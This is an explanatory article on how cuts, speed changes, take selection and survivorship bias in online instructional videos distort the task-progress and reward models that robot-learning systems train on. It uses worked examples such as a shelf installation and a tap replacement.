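# Editing, take selection and survivorship bias in online instructional video

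## How machines learn rewards and progress from videos of people

Online instructional videos show people how to do practical tasks, such as cooking a dish, changing a tap or knitting a sleeve. Makers usually edit the footage to shorten the waiting, remove mistakes and keep the best of several takes (continuous recordings of one attempt at a task or step). They also tend to upload the projects that worked. This is mostly convenient for people learning the task, but researchers also use very large collections of these videos to train machine learning systems, including ones that judge how well a robot is doing a household task. The training data therefore lacks whatever the makers left out.

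### Why researchers learn rewards from video

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy chooses actions, a reward function gives each outcome a numerical reward, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. Because the reward is the only measure of good behaviour, any mistake in the reward function affects how the policy learns to behave.

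Writing such a function by hand is hard. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to lift an object off the ground. A sensible reward would increase with the object's height, but a robot with only a camera cannot measure that height directly. Longer household jobs need many such measurements and rules for combining them, and the work has to be repeated for each new task. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, a survey by McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), concludes that manual reward design is difficult to scale to general-purpose robots in unstructured surroundings.

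The alternative is a reward model, a learned function that scores how good a state or a course of action is. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods for robots. Some models judge whether the task has succeeded. Others estimate how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much time is left. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that progress estimates are of interest because a success signal at the end gives no information about whether an action in the middle moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work. With only that signal, a robot may make hundreds of moves in a long task before it gets any useful feedback.

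Video of people is attractive training data because there is so much of it, whereas robot demonstrations usually need an operator to steer the machine through each recording. But video contains no motor commands, forces or reward labels. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that this missing information may matter less for reward functions than for policies. A reward function can often work from the picture alone, while a policy may need data on how hard to press.

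Researchers derive rewards from video in several ways. One method uses a network to convert a video of the robot and a sentence describing the task into two lists of numbers, and gives a higher reward the better the lists match. Another scores robot footage by how probable it is under a model that has learned to continue videos of people. A third uses time. Zhang and colleagues note that many methods assume later frames in a successful demonstration are closer to completion than earlier ones. Timestamps can then serve as labels, so supervision requires very little labeling work, but any edit that changes a video's timing also changes the labels.

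### What a full recording of one shelf would show

Editing and selection in instructional videos can affect what a machine learns about task progress, difficulty and failure tolerance.

Suppose a woman films herself in one continuous take as she fits a shelf to a plaster wall. She marks the holes, drills the first one and pushes in a plastic plug. The plug spins in the crumbling plaster. A thicker plug spins too, so she fills the hole and switches to an anchor made for hollow walls. After 70 minutes both brackets are up, but the spirit level shows a tilt, so she takes one bracket down and mounts it again. After 105 minutes the shelf is level and holding books.

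Task progress is the share of the job she has completed at a given moment. In the full recording, progress rises, stalls for a long while at the first hole, and drops when the bracket comes down. An event that undoes progress like this is a setback.

The difficulty of a job is the time, materials and repeated work it takes a person of a given skill, together with the chance that an attempt fails. This job took 105 minutes and two useless plugs, and the bracket had to be mounted twice. One recording isn't enough to estimate the chance of failure, but a few hundred uncut recordings of the same job could be, if they included the attempts that ended with a call to a builder.

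Failure tolerance is how many failed attempts, and how much lost time or damage, a person accepts before stopping or changing plans. The woman tolerated two loose plugs before she changed her method. She accepted a patch of filler behind the bracket, but not a tilt.

If an editor cuts the recording down to a six-minute tutorial with one hole, one anchor and a level shelf, progress appears to rise without a break. Fitting a shelf appears to take six minutes, or perhaps half an hour to a viewer who allows for editing. The tutorial contains no evidence about failure tolerance, because nothing in it fails.

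### Edited tutorials: HowTo100M

HowTo100M is the main research collection of web tutorials. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built it to teach a model how spoken words relate to video, and did not design it for learning rewards. They took a list of tasks from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and kept the 23,611 that involve physical work. For each task, they searched YouTube for "how to" followed by the task's name. This produced 1.22 million videos, which average 6.5 minutes each and total 134,472 hours, or about 15 years.

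Miech and colleagues kept only videos that had English subtitles and ranked among the top 200 search results for their task, since lower results may have little to do with the query. They removed videos with fewer than 100 views because these are often of poor quality or amateurish. They also removed videos with fewer than 100 words of subtitles, which give too little text to learn from, and videos longer than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). The resulting collection still included some videos that weren't instructional. Of 100 random videos they labelled by hand, 71 were instructional, 12 were vlogs, and 7 were product reviews or advertisements.

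These choices are reasonable for matching words to pictures, but they make the collection less reliable for estimating how long a job takes or how often it goes wrong. The uncut shelf recording runs to 6,300 seconds, more than three times the limit, so it could not have entered the collection. It would also contain long stretches without speech, and few people would watch it. The threshold on views may also remove videos in which more goes wrong, if those tend to be the amateurish ones that nobody watches, but this is a guess.

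The resulting error is called survivorship bias, and it comes from drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a filter. The classic example dates from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald worked on estimating aircraft vulnerability from the damage on planes that returned. In the usual telling, the returning bombers had many holes in the fuselage but few in the engines, because most bombers hit in the engines had crashed. Someone looking only at the returning bombers might have armoured the fuselage, even though engine hits were more deadly.

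Instructional videos are selected for success. A thousand videos that end with a level shelf don't show how many people cracked the plaster and stopped. Editors make a similar selection within each video, keeping the attempts that worked and cutting the rest.

### Continuous recordings: Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS

Other footage comes from people who wear a camera during ordinary activities. Researchers call this video egocentric because the camera has roughly the wearer's view. EPIC-KITCHENS shows cooking and other kitchen work in people's homes, and its first release had 432 videos totaling 55 hours. Ego4D is far larger and covers many more kinds of activity. *Ego Guidance* (2026), a robot-training study that still relies on Ego4D, reports that the dataset has 3,976 hours of raw video.

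Typical videos in the two families are similar in length. The first EPIC-KITCHENS videos average between seven and eight minutes, close to the HowTo100M figure. The families differ in whether eight minutes of video represent eight minutes of work. If somebody drops a spoon in a continuous recording, the fall, the search under the table and the rinsing all stay in, at their original speed.

Continuity within a clip, meaning no sharp scene changes, is valuable to a method that learns from time. McCarthy and colleagues note that many methods for learning from video assume it. People who scrape video from the web often have to create it by splitting each video at its cuts and treating the pieces as separate clips. This prevents a model from learning across a visible break, but it does not restore the time missing between the pieces.

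Continuous recordings are not a representative sample of human attempts either, because volunteers mostly cook dishes they already know and are aware of the camera. These recordings are also much scarcer than web video, which is why interest in web video persists despite its defects. HowTo100M contains about 34 times as many hours as Ego4D.

### Which reward models learned from which footage

Several of the best-known video reward models learned from continuous recordings. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained their model, VIP, on Ego4D. VIP converts each image into a list of numbers, so that the distance between a frame and a goal image reflects the number of time steps between them. A robot then earns reward for any action that reduces this distance to a picture of the finished task. With a standard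 planning method and no further training, VIP solved about 30% of the test tasks, and about 45% when the planner had more computing time. Rival representations did worse with more computing time, because the planner found actions that scored well without doing the task.

Despite its title, *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training* (Bhateja, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also used Ego4D for its human video, in a pre-processed version that earlier projects had used. Its system, V-PTR, learns a value function, which estimates how much future reward to expect from a situation, and then refines it on robot data. Liang and colleagues list three more models that use EPIC-KITCHENS: LIV, PROGRESSOR and DecisionNCE. An earlier model, DVD, doesn't fit neatly into either family. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (2021) trained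 it on robot demonstrations and on Something-Something V2, which consists of short clips that volunteers filmed on request, each showing one simple action.

RoboCLIP is the clearest case of a reward that depends on web tutorials. Sontakke and colleagues used a video-and-language network already trained on HowTo100M, without training it further. They chose it partly because HowTo100M clips usually show people from a third-person view, and their robot cameras film from a similar view. After each attempt by a simulated robot, the method reduces the video to 32 frames, and the network converts it into a list of numbers. The network also converts a description of the task, either a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer" or a single demonstration video. The reward is the dot product of the two lists, given only at the end of the attempt. Policies trained this way did two to three times as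 well as competing imitation methods before any training on the true task reward.

In their survey, Liang and colleagues list RoboCLIP's training data as "No RRM training" because the reward itself was not trained. Tutorials still affect the reward through the pretraining of the network behind it, and Liang and colleagues warn that a frozen network keeps the biases of its pretraining. Which biases it has depends on how it learned. Miech and colleagues cut their videos into clips of about four seconds, one for each line of subtitles. A network trained on those clips has little chance to learn false timings for a whole task, but it can still learn what an action looks like when it goes well while seeing few examples of the same action going wrong.

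Editing affects VIP and V-PTR less directly than it affects models that start from web video, because the recordings VIP and V-PTR learn from preserve real elapsed time. Whatever selection went into those recordings still affects both.

### Web video in recent systems

Newer work has not moved decisively towards YouTube. *Large Reward Models* (2026) draws on 24 sources (20 robot datasets, two egocentric and two simulated), none of which are web tutorials. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) also starts from egocentric video, but bases its reward on the predicted motion of points on objects, and reports much better results than earlier methods based on temporal distance.

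The obstacles are partly practical. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) notes that internet videos lack the depth and 3D hand positions that robot training needs, and that converting them into robot motions takes extensive processing and often fails. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) find that the human video used to train robot policies consists largely of curated demonstrations in which people move like a robot. They consider it an open question what makes everyday internet video useful to a robot.

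The most notable projects that use YouTube directly rely on videos that differ considerably from tutorials. *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (2024) learned rewards for simulated robots from 10- to 15-second clips of a spider, a dog and human athletes moving. Sontakke and colleagues describe an earlier project that tuned an image-and-text model on YouTube videos of people playing Minecraft and used it as a reward.

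Pretraining is a broader route by which online video reaches these systems. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2 learned from over one million hours of internet video and then needed fewer than 62 hours of robot video before it could plan movements for real robot arms. It is not a reward model, since it learned without a task-specific reward, and "internet video" covers much more than how-to footage. Some recent evaluators, such as GVL and TOPReward, use a general-purpose vision-language model to judge progress. The inventory by Liang and colleagues lists their source only as a frozen model, so it doesn't show how many edited tutorials that model was trained on.

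## What creators cut, speed up, reshoot and leave unpublished

Editing removed 99 of the 105 minutes it took to fit the shelf, but it is only one of four filters between a how-to project and its viewers. The maker cuts and speeds up the recording, chooses the best take of each step, and decides whether the project is worth uploading. The platform's ranking then determines how many people see it. Researchers have studied editing in some detail, but they know very little about abandoned projects because makers rarely upload them.

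### Cuts and speed changes within a take

The most detailed account of editing comes from the research behind DemoCut, a 2013 semi-automatic video editor for amateurs. *Designing Video-Based Interactive Instructions*, a doctoral thesis (Chi, 2016), describes how the team first analysed 20 highly rated YouTube videos on electronics and science, craft, home repair, art and food. The videos averaged about five minutes, and the longest ran just over nine. In 60% of them, the maker had sped up repetitive work such as driving screws or chopping vegetables. Many makers separated the sound from the picture, so the narration continued at normal speed while the hands moved faster.

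The team also interviewed the makers of six of these videos, including a group of three who made one together. Filming took between an hour and a day, and editing typically took another 6 to 12 hours. All of them wanted a final video of a reasonable length, 5 to 10 minutes. Even one hour of filming is six times the length of a ten-minute video, although some of that hour presumably went on moving the camera and setting out tools.

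The amateurs tended to film in one take and narrate as they worked, so their raw footage included long repetitive stretches and mistakes, such as walking out of frame to fetch a forgotten tool. They removed this material to keep the video lively while still giving viewers enough information to follow the job. One maker's rule was to cut anything the video could do without.

DemoCut builds these habits into software. The user watches the raw recording and marks steps, important actions, close-ups, supplies and "cut-outs", which are moments to remove because something blocked the view or the demonstrator made a mistake. The program can't recognise mistakes by itself. For each cut-out marker, it searches the frames on either side until the picture changes noticeably or it reaches another marker. It then adjusts these boundaries to avoid cutting through speech and skips the segment between them.

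DemoCut shows a skip of up to 15 seconds as a fade through black, and for a longer one it adds a title such as "2 minutes later". It treats unmarked stretches without sound or movement the same way. Viewers can therefore tell that two minutes are missing, but not whether the maker spent them correcting an error, waiting for glue to dry or standing in front of the camera.

Other segments are shortened without losing any of the action. If the maker talks on and off while working, DemoCut removes the pauses from the narration and speeds up the picture to fit. How long an action lasts on screen then depends on how much the maker said about it. Ten minutes of painting with 20 seconds of remarks could shrink to 20 seconds. If the words have to match the picture, the user can instead choose an effect that plays the narrated parts at normal speed and cuts the footage between them. This produces jump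 cuts, where the action leaps forward within a single take.

The team tested the program on seven jobs that they recorded and marked up themselves. Chi reports that the average video length fell from 10 minutes 46 seconds to 4 minutes 10 seconds, but the seven edited lengths in the thesis average 4 minutes 16 seconds.

| Job | Raw footage | Edited video | Share of time kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics tutorial (XBee radio module) | 7:01 | 3:27 | 49% |
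| Paper pipe robot | 10:55 | 4:40 | 43% |
| Ribbons for straps | 10:03 | 4:23 | 44% |
| Fixing a front light | 6:32 | 2:12 | 34% |
| Grassy head | 9:28 | 5:29 | 58% |
| Potato stamps | 16:38 | 4:05 | 25% |
| Salad dressing | 14:46 | 5:38 | 38% |

The potato stamp video took more than twice as long to record as the electronics tutorial, but the two edited videos differ by only 38 seconds. No single multiplier, such as an average, would convert the length of an edited video into working time, even when the same software does the editing.

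These figures and interviews are more than a decade old, and they have other limits. The table shows what DemoCut did to the researchers' own footage, and makers on YouTube may remove more or less. The 60% figure doesn't measure how common editing is, because the team considered only videos with visible cuts. They also required at least 1,000 views, few dislikes and a maker with more than five published how-to videos. The six interviewees were the first people to reply, and all were male.

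More recent research describes similar habits but doesn't measure them as closely. In *My toxic trait is thinking I'll remember this*, Drosos, Sarkar and Gordon (2024) interviewed eight influential makers of Excel tutorials. Some cut out the time a function takes to run, and even the pauses between spoken lines. One explained that "no one wants to sit there and watch Power Query load", referring to Excel's tool for importing data. Their TikTok and Instagram videos also have to be much shorter than the ones Chi studied, since tutorials there typically last less than a minute.

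Editing can slow an action down as well as speed it up. In a second experiment in Chi's thesis, ten people prepared recorded software demonstrations to narrate live. In an average demonstration of 44 segments, they sped up about three and slowed down about four, mostly to make the picture fit what they wanted to say. The total length fell only from 2 minutes 9 seconds to 2 minutes 5 seconds. A video's timing can therefore be wrong in many places even when its total length is nearly right.

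Some instructional videos have no original take to compare them with. *Automatic Instructional Video Creation from a Markdown-Formatted Tutorial* (Frey and Panovich, 2021) presents HowToCut, a program that turns a written tutorial into a video by converting the instructions into a synthetic voiceover and aligning the tutorial's pictures and clips with it. The pace of such a video depends on how long the sentences take to read aloud.

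### Choosing the best take

Take selection means choosing which of several recorded attempts appears in the video. The woman with the shelf could have hidden both loose plugs by drilling a new hole, filming again and using only the attempt where the anchor held. Viewers would see an unbroken recording of a real success, with no jump cut to suggest earlier attempts.

The clearest accounts of reshooting come from software tutorials. One maker of Excel videos told Drosos and colleagues that a slip as small as clicking on the wrong tab can lead to another take. The slip might be acceptable in a long YouTube tutorial, but a very short video needs a tighter sequence. Another was frustrated by having to return a workbook to its earlier state after a mistake to "make it look as if there were no interruptions".

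Retakes are harder in physical work than in software, because a carpenter who cuts a board too short needs another board, while someone who makes an error in a spreadsheet can usually reopen an older copy. The amateurs in Chi's study mostly recorded a single take and fixed it in editing, while the professionals wrote scripts first and recorded their narration separately. This suggests that take selection is less common in homemade repair videos than in polished software lessons, but neither study counted the takes.

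Rehearsal can hide errors without producing any rejected footage. Some makers of Excel videos practise the features they will demonstrate until they feel ready to record. They also tend to use invented data, and one removes any columns the lesson doesn't need. The clumsy first attempt may never have been filmed, so even the complete raw recording would show a practised performance on a problem designed to go well.

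Software can select takes too. *Investigating the Feasibility of Extracting Tool Demonstrations from In-Situ Video Content* describes recording people doing real tasks in an image editor and developing a rule for finding clips that would make good demonstrations. Experts and ordinary users then judged a sample of the clips. Because the full recordings still exist, a researcher studying selection could compare the chosen clips with the rest. An ordinary YouTube upload doesn't allow this comparison because it gives no access to the takes its maker rejected.

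### Projects that never go online

If the plaster had kept crumbling and the woman had called a builder, she would probably have uploaded nothing. Publication selection, the choice of which projects to upload, removes every part of a job, including the failed attempts and the decision to stop trying.

Leaving recordings unpublished is the hardest filter to measure. Chi's team asked the makers of published videos how they had produced them, and Drosos and colleagues recruited people who already published tutorials successfully. Neither method could show how many recordings makers never published. Makers plausibly abandon projects that go badly because few people would want to spend 6 to 12 hours editing a failure, but the interviews didn't test this.

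There is a little direct evidence that makers withdraw published videos. One Excel maker said that if viewers pointed out a major error, the team might change the video or take it down. A collection of videos gathered some years after upload may therefore contain fewer errors than one gathered when the videos were new.

The need for a publishable result can also change how creators work while recording. *Vibe coding* (2025) examines recordings of people who program by describing what they want to an AI model. One programmer considered testing a software interface but decided to "just wing it", so viewers couldn't see whether the test would have failed. The researchers interpret this decision as a wish to keep the video moving. Another programmer declared that "phase one is successfully done" at a convenient point for a video segment, and gave the video's length as the reason for stopping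 at certain points. Any problems in the next phase would then appear only in a later video, if the programmer published one.

### What the platform shows

Publishing a video does not guarantee it an audience. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) summarises a study of videos chosen at random from YouTube. Only 13% of them had more than 1,000 views, and the 16 most popular accounted for over half of all views in the sample. In the full paper, *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to describe YouTube without relying on what its search and recommendation systems show.

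Chi's minimum of 1,000 views would therefore exclude most of YouTube, and HowTo100M's minimum of 100 would exclude much of it too. TechSpot reports later figures from the same research programme, with a median of 41 views per upload as of mid-2024. These figures cover music, video games and family clips as well as tutorials, so they don't show what share of how-to videos would fall below either minimum.

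Makers change their videos in response to what they think the platform promotes, although ranking doesn't directly remove mistakes and an entertaining failure may well attract more viewers than a dull success. One of the Excel makers left out alternative keyboard shortcuts because "the algorithm is not going to push a video if it's too long". Others chose topics by looking at popular functions or trending searches. This is evidence of what makers believe about the recommendation system, and their beliefs can affect editing even if they are wrong.

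Viewers also push makers towards faster, shorter videos. One maker slowed some videos down after complaints about the pace, then found that some people wouldn't watch them. Another said that people scroll past a TikTok or Instagram tutorial unless it catches their attention in the first two or three seconds. But the cuts also hurt learners. When Drosos and colleagues analysed 360 comments on 90 Excel tutorials, missing steps were among the problems that prevented people from following along. Makers have to keep videos short enough to hold most viewers but long enough that they don't lose too many learners.

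### Mistakes that stay in

Not every how-to video is heavily edited. The 2013 paper on Chi's system, *DemoCut*, starts from the observation that amateur instructional videos are often one uninterrupted take, mistakes included. The program exists because many people lack the time or skill to edit. TechSpot reports that only 38% of YouTube videos show signs of editing, but that figure covers the whole site, not just how-to videos, and researchers may miss well-hidden cuts.

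The least edited videos are plentiful, but people are less likely to see them. Zuckerman and McGrady argue that people often misunderstand YouTube partly because they generalise from its popular content. Professional publishers also seem to edit more than ordinary users. Pew Research Center (2012) found that news organizations had edited 65% of the 133 YouTube news videos they produced, while citizens were more likely to share raw footage. Those videos are older and of a different kind, but the finding fits the contrast Chi found between professional and amateur makers.

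Creators can also cut the footage of a mistake but still warn viewers about it. A maker may tell viewers not to overtighten a screw, for example, without showing the plaster they cracked by doing so. *VideoMix* (2025), a system that combines several how-to videos about the same task, prompts a language model to extract tips from the transcripts, including "common mistakes to avoid". Learners can find out from such warnings what might go wrong, but usually not how long the repair took or how many attempts it needed.

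No one seems to have published counts of how often makers mention their own errors, and the categories researchers use for narration don't make such counts easy. *Vid2Coach* (2025), which turns how-to videos into task assistants, sorts sentences into eight main types, including greetings, methods, explanations and conclusions. None is specifically for a maker admitting that something has just gone wrong. A program that uses these categories won't separate such remarks from other speech, though the lack of a category doesn't prove that they are rare.

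Some creators leave errors in on purpose. Mike Bifulco, a software developer who teaches through livestreams, thinks showing "bumps and bruises" helps students. In *Some things I learned from live coding on Twitch*, he complains that traditional tutorials often show only the path where everything works, which leaves students at a disadvantage when they have to debug on their own. healeycodes, another programmer who livestreams, remembers being shocked by YouTube tutorials in which "proper" programmers wrote a whole project in one go.

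### What livestreams record

Livestreams are the closest available comparison, because a broadcaster can't remove an error before the audience sees it. Drosos and Guo (2021), in *Streamers Teaching Programming, Art, and Gaming*, analysed 20 archived streams, five each from web development, data science, digital art and gaming. The recordings ranged from about 10 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. Two researchers watched each one, looking for moments that might teach a learner how an expert works.

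They found many things that a tutorial maker would probably have cut. An artist laughed at a sketch, deleted it and drew it again. A data scientist thought a data set on the Women's World Cup in football was missing some data, so he wrote code to collect it from the web, then discovered that it was already in another table. He kept the unnecessary code as an example, so his audience saw the mistaken plan, the work he put into it and the moment he realised his error.

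In one video, a web developer ran into a series of problems while putting a site online. At the end, they apologised for the "mess" and said that in a perfect world they would redo it without mistakes. The top-voted commenter disagreed: "Watching you hilariously deal with typical everyday issues is the best part." The apology shows how strong the expectation of a clean performance is, even in a format that people enjoy partly because things go wrong.

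In interviews for *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming* (2020), one viewer of programming streams wanted to see how a person thinks and makes mistakes, and objected that many people edit their videos "too harshly", leaving "one fluid front-to-back program with no mistakes". The interviewees had chosen to watch livestreams, so their preferences probably differ from those of someone who needs to fix a leaking tap quickly.

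The comparison with tutorials is useful but rough. Drosos and Guo looked for kinds of teaching moments and didn't calculate the number of errors per hour. They also didn't compare the same person's streams and edited tutorials, which would be a much better test of what editing removes. Their sample consists of computer work and games, so we can't infer from it how often physical jobs go wrong. A burnt pan or a badly drilled wall also takes longer to fix than a bad sketch, which a streamer can delete in a second.

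Live streams avoid some of the filters that recorded tutorials go through. *The Other Side of the Screen* (2025) notes that they need less preparation than recorded lessons. Viewers also have less information for choosing a polished one. An upcoming stream has no ratings or view counts, according to *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming*. But streamers can rehearse, and one viewer in that study objected to streamers who copied and pasted code they had written beforehand. Archives may also be selective, since streamers can choose not to keep recordings of sessions that went badly.

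The audience also changes the work. Viewers in several streams that Drosos and Guo studied spotted typing errors or helped to find faults, so the streamers may have recovered faster than they would have alone. Attending to viewers can also make the job longer. *An Exploratory Study of Live-Streamed Programming* (2019), based on 20 hours of video from seven developers, found that streamers struggled to keep viewers engaged while they worked. In one of the streams in *Vibe coding*, a programmer stopped to play a game on her own website because a viewer wanted a particular achievement. The recording includes this time, although the programming task didn't require it.

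## How cuts and speed changes distort progress estimates

Methods that learn from a video's timing measure time in frames, so they treat an hour of work that lasts five minutes on screen as a five-minute job. The amount of distortion depends on how a method turns frames into a training signal. Some methods use a frame's position in the video, others count the steps between two frames, and others use only the order in which frames appear.

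### Position, distance and order

Position is the simplest signal. Frame t of a video with T frames gets the progress label

p = t/T

so the label rises from almost 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and a network learns to predict it from the picture. Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023), in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, trained reward functions this way on 1,028 short EPIC-KITCHENS clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges. The drawer model then guided a real robot as it learned to open a drawer.

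Position labels count every second of a video as equal progress on the job. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *UR-VC* that this makes rewards uniform when a method rewards the rise in the label over the next H frames. At frame t of a T-frame video, the rise is (t + H)/T − t/T, or H/T, so smoothing a cloth, waiting and dropping the cloth all earn the same reward.

Temporal distance is the number of time steps between two frames. Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, train a network d to predict it from a current image and a goal image. For two frames that are δ steps apart, the network minimises

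(d(s_t, s_(t+δ)) − δ)²

where s_t is frame t. Any later frame can serve as the goal, so a single video yields many training pairs. Their training clips came from Something-Something V2 and lasted four seconds on average. On five simulated robot tasks, the resulting reward sped up learning by as much as 18 times. In a second version, the network doesn't predict a number of steps. It learns to give similar representations to frames within 0.2 seconds of each other and to push apart frames separated by more than 0.4 seconds.

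VIP also learns temporal distance, but it discounts steps that lie further ahead. Ma and colleagues define a training reward r of −1 for every frame that isn't the goal and 0 for the goal itself. The value V(o; g) of a frame o, given a goal g, is the sum of the rewards still to come, with each further step multiplied once more by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. VIP learns this value by solving

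max over φ, min over V of (1 − γ) E[V(o₀; g)] + log E[exp(r(o, g) + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g))]

Here φ is the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, o₀ is the first frame of a clip, o and o′ are neighbouring frames, and E is an average over the training videos. Minimising over V lowers the first frame's value, while the exponential term stops any frame's value from falling far below the value implied by the next frame. In practice, Ma and colleagues set V to minus the distance between φ(o) and φ(g).

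Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, divide the distance between frames u and v by the length of the video:

d(u, v) = (v − u)/(T − 1)

TimeRewarder trains a network to predict how far apart two frames are in a video, as a fraction of the video's length. This distance lies between −1 and 1, is negative when the later frame comes first, and is almost exactly the difference between the two frames' position labels. The network trains on pairs in both directions, and the robot's reward at each moment is the predicted distance from one camera frame to the next. On ten simulated tasks, with 100 videos of scripted demonstrations for each, this method produced nearly perfect success on nine.

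Frame order discards the amount of time altogether. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, give each frame s a score u(s) and model the probability that frame i comes later than frame j as

exp(u(s_i)) / (exp(u(s_i)) + exp(u(s_j)))

Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of each pair's true order. The reward then depends on the probability that the robot's current state comes later than the starting state. Yang and colleagues call the ranking "agnostic to time required to reach the state", but they assume that the demonstrations are optimal and always move towards the goal.

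### A one-hour job in a five-minute video

Suppose a man replaces a kitchen tap in an hour. He spends 5 minutes on preparation, 40 minutes fitting the tap in the cramped space under the sink, and 15 minutes sealing it and checking for leaks. His video runs for 5 minutes. The table shows how position labels divide the job, and how much reward a model that had learned those labels perfectly would give per minute of real work.

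| Stage | Real time | Share of real time | Time on screen | Share of video | Reward per real minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 5 min | 8% | 1.5 min | 30% | 0.060 |
| Fitting | 40 min | 67% | 1 min | 20% | 0.005 |
| Finishing | 15 min | 25% | 2.5 min | 50% | 0.033 |

Fitting takes up two thirds of the job but only a fifth of the edited video, so a minute of fitting adds one twelfth as much to the progress estimate as a minute of preparation. In an uncut recording, every minute would add 0.017.

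The distortion appears when the model scores somebody working at normal speed, not in the edited video, where the labels rise evenly from 0 to 1. After 5 minutes, with preparation finished, the model's progress estimate is 30%, which implies that the whole job will take about 17 minutes. After 45 minutes, with the tap in place, the estimate is 50%, which implies 90 minutes. The estimate is too high for the first 24 minutes or so and too low from then on.

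A robot learning from this reward would get very little guidance on whether it was doing well during fitting, the longest stage. If the model's estimate varies by 0.01 from frame to frame, progress can be distinguished from the noise after ten seconds of preparation, but only after two minutes of fitting.

The effect is stronger when a method selects footage by progress. Zhao and colleagues mark the 20% of frames with the largest rise in progress as good examples for training a robot policy. They don't use edited tutorials, but with the tap video's labels, the same rule would choose all 5 minutes of preparation, 7 minutes of finishing and none of the fitting from a real-time recording of the job.

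Errors in the timeline do less harm when the progress reward is added to a separate signal for success, as Liu and colleagues do, because they don't change what counts as a finished task. A classic result in reinforcement learning shows that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it is exactly the discounted change in some score of the state, however badly that score is scaled. Progress rewards only approximate this form, but to the extent that they do, a distorted timeline slows learning without changing its target. The result doesn't help when someone uses the same estimate to select training footage or predict when a job will end.

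The usual way of checking a progress model would not detect this problem. Chang and colleagues tested their reward functions by rank correlation with frame order, which measures whether later frames score higher but not by how much. The tap model would score perfectly because its estimates rise throughout, as real progress does.

The table would look the same whether the man sped up the footage of the fitting 40-fold or cut 39 minutes from it, but the training data would differ. Speeding it up keeps sparse frames from the whole stage, including the awkward moments with a spanner, whereas a jump cut removes the states between its two ends. The model then has to extrapolate to score those states when a robot reaches them.

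Makers also edit differently from one another. The moment a tap is fitted would be labelled 0.50 in this video and 0.75 in an uncut one. A network that can't tell the two videos apart will predict a value in between. If it can, it may link progress to the wrong features, since Zhao and colleagues warn that a model can explain such variation by incidental cues such as appearance or speed. In tutorials, those cues could include captions or studio lighting. More videos would help if the timing errors were independent, but makers tend to shorten the same dull stages.

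### Elapsed time is only a proxy

The uncut hour can also distort progress. If the man spent 25 of the 40 fitting minutes waiting for oil to loosen a rusted nut, fitting would take up 67% of the hour but only 43% of the active work, so cutting the wait would make the timeline a better record of the work. The five-minute video, which gives fitting 20%, would still show less than half of its actual share.

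In some of the clips Alakuijala's team used, the camera kept running after the person had finished the task. This idle time caused a small problem, because the network learned that a finished scene could be some distance from itself. The team had to subtract that baseline from the reward. Trimming the ends of the clips would have helped.

Uncut recordings also contain setbacks, and a progress label based on a frame's position in the recording keeps rising through them. The robot recordings in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) all end in success, but in the bottle-scanning task annotators marked 400 errors, such as empty grasps and dropped objects, covering 22,002 frames.

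Zhao and colleagues estimated how common such reversals are in 150 recordings of robots flattening and folding cloth. They adjusted each frame's progress label based on when similar states occurred in other recordings. After the adjustment, progress fell noticeably over roughly the next 1.7 seconds for 13.4% of frames, though the team had no independent measure of true progress to check this estimate against. The adjusted labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, so a high correlation doesn't rule out such reversals.

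Progress can also be defined without reference to time. *ProgressCompass* (2026) counts completed steps, so each step of a three-step tap job would add a third of the total progress, however long it took.

### Cutting 80 of 100 steps

Temporal distance responds to cuts differently because of the discount. Under VIP's training reward, a frame that is k steps from the goal has the value

V = −1 − γ − γ² − … − γ^(k−1) = −(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

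Liu and colleagues derive the same sum for an expert who always takes the best route. With γ = 0.98, a frame 100 steps from the goal has a value of about −43.4. If an editor removes 80 of those steps, the same frame is 20 steps from the goal in the edited video and its value rises to about −16.6, even though the scene and the work left to do are unchanged.

A cut can reverse a comparison between two routes. Suppose another video, with no cuts, shows a different way of doing the job and starts 50 steps before the end. Its first frame has a value of −31.8. That frame should rank above the one that is really 100 steps from the end, but the cut in the other video makes it rank below. A robot that follows these values would choose the slower route because its video was more heavily edited.

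The position of the cut matters too. With γ = 0.98, no value can fall below −50, so frames far from the goal all have nearly the same value. Removing 80 steps from a stretch of 500 changes the value by less than 0.01. A long tutorial could lose a lot of footage near the beginning with almost no effect on its earliest values, although those values are also of little use to a robot.

These figures assume that the network learns the value exactly, but VIP's distances only approximate it. They also describe what would happen if VIP were trained on edited tutorials instead of Ego4D.

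Cuts and speed changes also distort other versions of temporal distance. The 0.2-second window in Alakuijala's second version is harmless in a continuous clip, but at a jump cut it would teach the network to treat a bare sink and a fitted tap as nearly the same state. If the maker speeds up the footage by a factor of 40, the window covers 8 seconds of work.

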